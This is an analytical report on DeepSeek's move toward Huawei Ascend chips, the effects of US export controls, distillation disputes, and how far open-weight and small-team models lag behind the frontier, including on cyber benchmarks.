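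Huawei has shown that pretraining on its Ascend chips is possible. In 2025 its researchers reported training Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. That took about 1.1×10²⁵ operations, slightly more than V4-Pro took. An independent developer has less reason than Huawei to accept the extra trouble of using Ascend. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on site, and had gone back to Nvidia chips after repeated failures.

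DeepSeek now reportedly plans to try again to train a model on Huawei chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites industry sources in a Chinese newspaper, and *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports a 2027 target. DeepSeek's next models may be much larger. The Information has reported that the company is training one with two trillion parameters and plans to reach eight trillion, according to 快科技's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026).

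### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, combines two dies (pieces of silicon) in one package. The Ascend 950 series followed in 2026 in two versions. The PR version has cheaper memory and is mainly for processing users' input, while the DT version has faster memory for generating answers and for training. The table's figures for Huawei's chips are those the company announced.

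| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 180 GB | 8.0 TB/s |

The Ascend 950 has a lower TPP than the older 910C but, unlike the 910C, it supports the eight-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek used for V3. It is still about half as fast as an H200, so 快科技's estimate that 30,000 Ascend 950s could replace about the same number of H200s is hard to accept.

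Huawei makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910C chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system was about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's 72-chip rack at 16-bit arithmetic but used almost four times as much power. China can supply that power more easily than it can supply advanced chips.

Fast links also suit DeepSeek's models. The V4 report calculates that a chip can hide the traffic between experts as long as

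peak speed / link speed ≤ 6,144 operations per byte

An Ascend 950 running at a quadrillion eight-bit operations a second would need 163 gigabytes a second of link bandwidth, and Huawei announced about 2,000. Large Ascend clusters are therefore more likely to be limited by the speed of each chip, its reliability or the software than by the links.

### Replacing CUDA

CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. It includes a compiler, a set of tuned routines and a library for moving data between chips. Huawei also has its own deep learning library, MindSpore, which it made free in 2020. Because most developers already have code in PyTorch, Huawei also supplies a plug-in that sends PyTorch calculations to Ascend chips. A simple program may need only a few changes to run on them, but an unusual model still depends on routines tuned for the chip.

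DeepSeek has started to fill that gap. On 30 September 2026 it announced programming tools for Ascend that it had developed with Huawei, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). They include an Ascend version of TileLang, which lets programmers write routines for Nvidia and Huawei chips in the same language, though they may still have to tune the routines separately for each chip. DeepSeek also adapted several of its own libraries, including DeepGEMM and DeepEP.

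DeepSeek then released the software it uses to run its models. The first version of this program, DeepInfer, came out on 20 October (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026), and the production code for Huawei's Ascend chips followed on 1 December. Chu (2026) notes that developers had tuned most such software for CUDA, so Huawei's users had to adapt it themselves (*Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*).

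In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis describe the partnership as an exchange between Huawei, which lacks a leading laboratory to prove its chips, and DeepSeek, which "cannot buy the compute it needs". They call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. A commentator quoted by Reuters reporter Baptista in April was more cautious, saying it remained difficult to move developers away from Nvidia.

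### How many chips Huawei can make

Better software doesn't help a developer who can't get enough chips. Huawei's usual manufacturer, the Chinese company SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits. SMIC uses an older type and has to expose some layers several times, which raises costs and causes more defects. According to the Washington think tank CSIS, Huawei also built up a stock of dies from TSMC, which had made more than two million of them for an intermediary. Huawei can't replace those dies once it has used them.

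The supply of high-bandwidth memory also limits Huawei's chip production. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024, so Huawei has relied on stockpiles and on developing its own supply. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, might produce about two million stacks in 2026. At eight stacks each, that would be enough for 250,000 Ascend 910Cs.

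Shan and Patel report that only a fraction of Huawei's Ascend 950 dies and memory stacks meet the intended specification. Huawei therefore sells many versions of the chip and pairs weaker dies with weaker memory.

Published estimates of Huawei's AI chip output vary widely. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported a plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. If each die were as fast as a 910C die, they would equal about 600,000 H100s, or 4% of the world total that Epoch AI counted in late 2025. McGuire, who supports strict controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, with the share falling because Nvidia was growing faster.

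### A shortage that users can see

DeepSeek has been open about its lack of compute. Liang said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, an update to V3, DeepSeek said the model's general knowledge was narrower partly because it was trained with less compute. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research.

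Running a model for many users takes far more hardware than storing it. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek processes users' input to V3 on groups of 32 H800s and generates the answers on groups of 320. When V4 came out, DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for Pro as for Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity". It expected Pro's price to fall sharply once Ascend 950 systems arrived in large numbers later in the year.

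Instead, DeepSeek replaced Pro with a more efficient model, V4.1-Flash, which it announced in September (DeepSeek, 2026). V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters but uses only eight billion for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. It also needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory, one of Huawei's scarcest parts, to store the text it has already processed. DeepSeek considered the new model better and cheaper to run, so it began redirecting V4-Pro requests to it until a V4.1-Pro was ready. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, found that early outside tests showed good value but not a clear lead in ability.

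DeepSeek's first published figures for Huawei's Ascend chips come from a two-hour sample. Requests averaged 98,000 tokens, and the system wrote about 138 tokens a second for each user, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek charges about 1.5 cents off-peak for a request with 98,000 tokens of new input, and twice that at busy times. Input that the system has already stored costs about a fiftieth as much. The sample shows that Huawei's chips can carry a substantial commercial service, but it doesn't show how quickly they process new text, because most of the input was already stored.

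### What distillation contributed

American companies say that DeepSeek also saved compute by copying their models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation from its models, and it repeated the accusation to Congress in February 2026. That month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

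Even at 10,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's reported 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.5 billion tokens, a tiny amount compared with the 33 trillion used to pretrain V4-Pro. But a small amount of data can be valuable in post-training. Anthropic said DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade answers. Arab News' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia’s best chip despite US ban* (2026) similarly describes distillation as an established model judging a newer one's answers.

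The best public evidence of what distillation can do comes from DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1. DeepSeek separately trained two copies of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. One copy reached 47% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after extensive trial-and-error training. The other was trained on about 800,000 selected examples, most of them R1's solutions, and reached 72.6% with much less compute. A developer with access to a stronger model can therefore skip much of the expensive training. But the experiment used a small model and a much stronger teacher, and distillation helps less as the student's ability approaches the teacher's.

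DeepSeek has denied deliberately distilling OpenAI's models for V3. When *Nature* published the R1 research in September 2025, DeepSeek said that V3's pretraining text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers from OpenAI's models. This denial doesn't cover V4. Critics of the American companies say those companies also trained on other people's writing without asking.

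Distillation can also be legitimate. To build V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in subjects such as maths and coding. A single general model then wrote its own answers, and training moved its predictions for each token closer to those of the specialists.

US laboratories have made copying harder. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its output to develop competing models. The company shows customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and since 2025 some have had to verify their identity to use its most advanced models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by Chinese entities from using its services, wherever they operate. Such terms are hard to enforce against people who use false names or buy access through resellers. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of V4's ability came from American models.

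### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which the controls have covered since late 2023. V3 is therefore weak evidence about the current controls, although it is often cited as proof that the controls failed. It does show that limiting only the links between chips was a mistake.

V4 is a better test. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best models by three to six months in reasoning, and Epoch AI's estimates suggest that this is a good result for the compute it used. Epoch estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 5×10²⁵ operations, five times as many as V4-Pro's pretraining. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a fifth of the compute should have been enough to match GPT-5 about eight months later, when V4 appeared. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro beat a later model, GPT-5.2, on standard reasoning tests.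 Distillation or tests that overstate its ability could explain why V4-Pro did better than expected, and the tenfold rate is very uncertain.

V4's implications for the chip controls depend on which chips DeepSeek used to train it. If it used smuggled Blackwells, enforcement failed, but DeepSeek also thought those chips were worth a serious legal risk. If it used mostly older or legally rented Nvidia chips, the rules still allowed it to train a strong model. Pretraining V4-Pro would take about a year on the 758 H100s that a Chinese company can now rent from one foreign data centre without a licence. Few developers would wait that long, since the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

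The other reading is that the controls restrict how much Chinese developers can do. A single training run uses only part of a company's compute. If DeepSeek really had 50,000 GPUs in early 2025, it could have repeated V3's training on them in two or three days, even allowing for the slower chips among them. Most of its remaining compute would have gone to experiments and to serving users, which is where Lin felt the shortage. V4-Pro's training also used only about a fiftieth of the compute that Epoch estimates for xAI's Grok 4, which was released nine months earlier.

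Complaints about chip shortages don't prove that the controls caused them, because American companies were also short of chips in 2026. National totals are better evidence. In March 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its database of AI supercomputers, and China had about 15%. The database covers only a small share of the world's machines, and Chinese owners often keep theirs secret. Smuggling could also add to China's total. If SemiAnalysis is right that 750,000 to a million restricted chips reached China, and each equals one or two H100s, they would amount to 5% to 13% of the world total that Epoch counted in late 2025.

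The United States would probably have led in compute even without the controls, since its companies started earlier and spend more. But DeepSeek's prices, its limited service in early 2026 and the premium that Chinese buyers pay for smuggled servers suggest that the controls reduced the company's access to chips. They seem to have limited the scale of Chinese AI more than the quality of its best published models.

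The chip controls have given DeepSeek a strong reason to improve Huawei's software. Engineers in any country can now download DeepSeek's code for Huawei's Ascend chips, and that work will remain useful even if the US government relaxes the controls.

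## How far behind the frontier developers using public inputs remain

Developers who rely on public data and on borrowed or rented chips are years behind the best closed models, which people can use only through their makers' services. The best open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind in 2026, but most of the leading ones come from well-funded companies, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China. That lag therefore measures how soon people can download an ability, and is a poor guide to how soon a small team can reproduce it.

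### How Epoch AI measures the lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the highest-scoring open-weight model released by then. It then finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better, and counts the days between the two dates. The published lag is the average of these daily lags over a period.

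Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6. That is higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0), from August 2025, but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), from 18 November 2025. By score alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it was released. The lag grows each day until a better open-weight model comes out.

Epoch AI's headline estimate of the lag is shorter than this. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. By that rule, the average lag was four months between January and May 2026. Epoch had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

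A plain comparison raises the 2026 figure to six months. The gap in scores averaged eight points, which supports the longer figure. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the leaders take about seven months to gain eight points. Four months is better read as the shortest lag that the data plausibly allow.

Later measurements are similar, and they change with each release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a gap of five ECI points on 1 September, after Moonshot and Z.ai had both released stronger models. It also estimates a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind as of 3 December. Amazon is far richer than Moonshot, so a large budget doesn't guarantee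 a short lag.

### Cyber skills

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking ability by giving models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, also found the two models similar in cyber skills. In overall ability, it rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

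AISI also ran a longer test, in which a model must break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months, so open-weight models seem to have narrowed the gap. But none had yet matched the unusually large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

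By October the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares it with closed models on a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI built the cyber version from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write a working attack.

A single benchmark can give a very different estimate of the lag. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But it scored below both on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can produce working attacks.

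### Private tests and unreleased models

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were eight to ten months behind closed models on private tests, whose owners keep the questions secret, and four to six months behind on public ones. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score, usually a multiple of 5%, and an open-weight model passing the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 reached in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The comparison excluded scores that no open-weight model had reached yet.

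The most likely reason for the difference is that developers tune their models to public tests. They may train on very similar questions, accidentally train on leaked ones, or keep whichever version of a model scores best. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models do worse on private tests, and suspects that their developers try harder to raise public scores. Developers of closed models have more paying customers, so they have more reason to improve their models on tasks that no benchmark covers.

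Part of the difference may be an artefact of testing. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse. Some private tests are also not fully private, since OpenAI had access to questions from one of the mathematics benchmarks. Both problems make the lag look longer. Still, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test that few developers are likely to have trained for, which involves reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

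Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging every generation of models by one set of benchmarks. Once most models get nearly full marks on an old test, its scores no longer show the gap, even if the leading models can now do harder tasks.

Benchmark comparisons can't include models that outsiders have never tested. For example, Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no score. Companies hold models back for safety, to save computing power or to hide their progress from rivals. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a measured lag of four months is really seven. Open-weight developers can delay releases too, as Z.ai did when it first offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, but leading closed companies have more progress to hide.

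### Fully open models and small teams

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) places Nvidia's Nemotron models between open-weight and fully open, because Nvidia has published much of their data but not all. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full data recipe. The usual figures for the gap between "open" models and the frontier therefore don't describe fully open ones, and nobody seems to publish a regular measure of the gap for fully open models or for small teams. Benchmark results allow rough estimates.

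| Model | Approximate lag behind the frontier at release |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Olmo 3 (fully open, from a non-profit) | 1 to 2 years |
| Covenant-72B (pooled computers) | At least 3 years |
| Puro-2B (university team, $6,900) | About 4 years |
| Karpathy's nanochat model ($73) | 7 years |

Olmo was an estimated 14 months or so behind the frontier when it was released. Its scores were close to those of Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which was seven months older. The largest Qwen 3 model scores 135.5 on the October 2025 version of Epoch AI's index, between OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which both came out seven months before Qwen 3. The true lag is probably longer, because the 32-billion-parameter Qwen is weaker than the largest one. Olmo was also trained on Qwen's answers, so a team that avoided distillation might be further behind still. If no better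 fully open model has appeared since, the lag is now more than two years.

Marin's current training run could shorten the lag. It is planned to use 2.5×10²⁴ operations, close to the 3×10²⁴ that Epoch lists for Kimi K2, a leading open-weight model from July 2025.

Covenant-72B, from March 2026, did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B. On Epoch's index, the chat version of Llama 2 scores 113 and the first GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126. So the frontier had passed Covenant's level at least three years earlier. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5, its best model of 2022, scored 57% on GSM8K and 48% on HumanEval. Puro-2B scored 60% and 31%. This suggests that Puro-2B is about four years behind the frontier, but the gap may be larger, since two tests are weak evidence, especially for a model trained on so much maths.

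These estimates could easily be wrong by half a year for Olmo and by more than a year for the small teams. The order of the groups is much more certain, because the differences between them are larger than these possible errors.

### Running a model on one gaming card

Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card matched frontier models from six to twelve months earlier. This finding applies only to running models that others have trained, since training them on such a card would be infeasible.

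Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. It can hold a model the size of Olmo 3, which has 32 billion parameters, if the user rounds each weight to four bits, because the weights then take up 16 gigabytes. Writing one token takes about 64 billion operations, which the card can do in a fraction of a millisecond, but reading the weights from memory takes about nine milliseconds. A 1,000-token answer would therefore take roughly ten seconds. Training the model at 16 bytes per parameter would need 512 gigabytes of memory. The main stage of Olmo 3's training took about 10²⁴ operations, which would take the card about 160 years at 200 trillion operations a second.

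The owner of a gaming card thus depends on a company or foundation to pay for training. The owner can adapt the downloaded model to a new task fairly cheaply, but can't train its successor. The strongest open-weight models are also far too big for one card. Kimi K2's trillion parameters would take up 500 gigabytes of memory even at four bits each.

### The "meek models" argument

Small budgets might still catch up if extra spending brings the leaders less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make this case with a formula for a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text. If C is the number of training operations,

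loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No model can remove the 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest falls by about 30% each time compute grows tenfold, so the reductions are large at first but soon become small.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies that spending by 3.57 each year. For both, better chips multiply effective compute by 1.4 a year and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. Putting these rates into the formula gives the following removable losses.

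| Years | Leader's spending | Meek developer's removable loss | Leader's removable loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader outspends the meek developer by a growing margin. With the older exponent from Kaplan and colleagues, the gap peaks after about ten years. The meek developer's progress comes entirely from the performance effect.

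A small gap in loss can still be noticeable. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal judge, who sees both models' predictions, would need to say which model is better with 95% confidence. By their formula, the judge needs about 13 tokens when the gap is widest, 30 after ten years and 80, or a short paragraph, after fifteen. A human reader would need more text, but the models, though similar, would still be distinguishable.

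The argument also depends on the assumption that predicting a fixed body of text is what matters. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a model can gain a useful skill while its loss barely improves. Arithmetic, for example, makes up very little of ordinary text, so learning it barely lowers a model's average error. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for models that learn by trial and error instead of imitating people.

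### When a measure has no ceiling

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that whether the gap closes depends on the measure. On any score with an upper limit, it eventually does. On a score without one, the leader keeps an advantage permanently unless the score grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

A follower can catch up with the leader on one measure of an ability while falling further behind on another. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and one mistake ruins it. A leader that fails on 0.5% of steps can finish a chain of 138 steps about half the time, while a follower that fails on 1% can manage only 69. If the failure rates later drop to 0.05% and 0.2%, the difference in accuracy per step shrinks from 0.5 percentage points to 0.15, but the leader can now handle 1,386 steps and the follower only 346. That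 difference would matter little to a company that checks each step by hand, but a company that wants to hand over a month's work would pay for the leader's model.

Chess is an example of the "meek" outcome. Engines keep improving with more computing power, but one running on any cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so the extra power doesn't help someone who only wants to beat a human.

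### What the evidence supports

Gundlach and colleagues checked their argument against real models and got a mixed result. The best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens have moved closer to the overall leaders, but rich companies train many of the models in that price range. When they compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap seemed constant or growing, though the data were inconclusive.

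Evidence is also mixed on whether open-weight models are catching up. AISI saw the cyber lag narrow after 2025, and Mozilla finds that the length of task open models can handle is doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. But the general lag measured by Epoch grew slightly, and in the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when R1 came out, and has widened since.

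These trends don't properly test the "meek" argument, because the leading open-weight developers don't have fixed budgets. DeepSeek used three times as much compute to pretrain V4-Pro as to pretrain V3. A fair test would track, year by year, the best model that anyone can train for a fixed sum such as $10,000. The falling cost of matching fixed targets such as GPT-2 shows that models trained on a fixed budget keep improving, but not that they are catching up with the leading models.

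However, developers of closed models have been first to reach some important new abilities. OpenAI introduced step-by-step reasoning models with o1-preview, and DeepSeek followed months later. The large cyber advance of April 2026 also came from closed models. Followers benefit from knowing that something is possible, and often from distillation, but neither helps them get there first. Fogelson and colleagues add that leaders can keep methods and data secret, which would slow the shared progress that the "meek" argument relies on. The argument still holds in the long run as long as some progress is shared, but catching up could take a very long time.

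### What the leaders spend

Frontier spending has so far grown about as fast as the "meek" argument assumes. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. Ai2's award from Nvidia and the US government averages $30 million a year, less than a thousandth of either company's annual figure.

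The large cloud companies spend more still. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that they were expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI that year, and Epoch AI says worldwide investment is approaching $1 trillion a year. Chinese developers have much less computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

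Much of this money goes to serving customers, and some to buildings and power that companies will use later. But customers also provide the revenue that justifies the next increase in spending, which is why Fogelson and colleagues consider revenue such an important measure. If revenue stops keeping pace with costs, the leaders will have to slow down, and followers could catch up sooner. The "meek" argument can't rest on growth at this rate continuing for long, because twenty years of it would turn $1,000 into more than $100 trillion, about the output of the world economy.

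For some dangerous abilities, the leaders' advantage matters less than when a freely available model becomes good enough. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, since closed models come with monitoring and an operator who can ban users. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove the safeguards that remain. A long attack on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker with a weaker model can also afford many more attempts.
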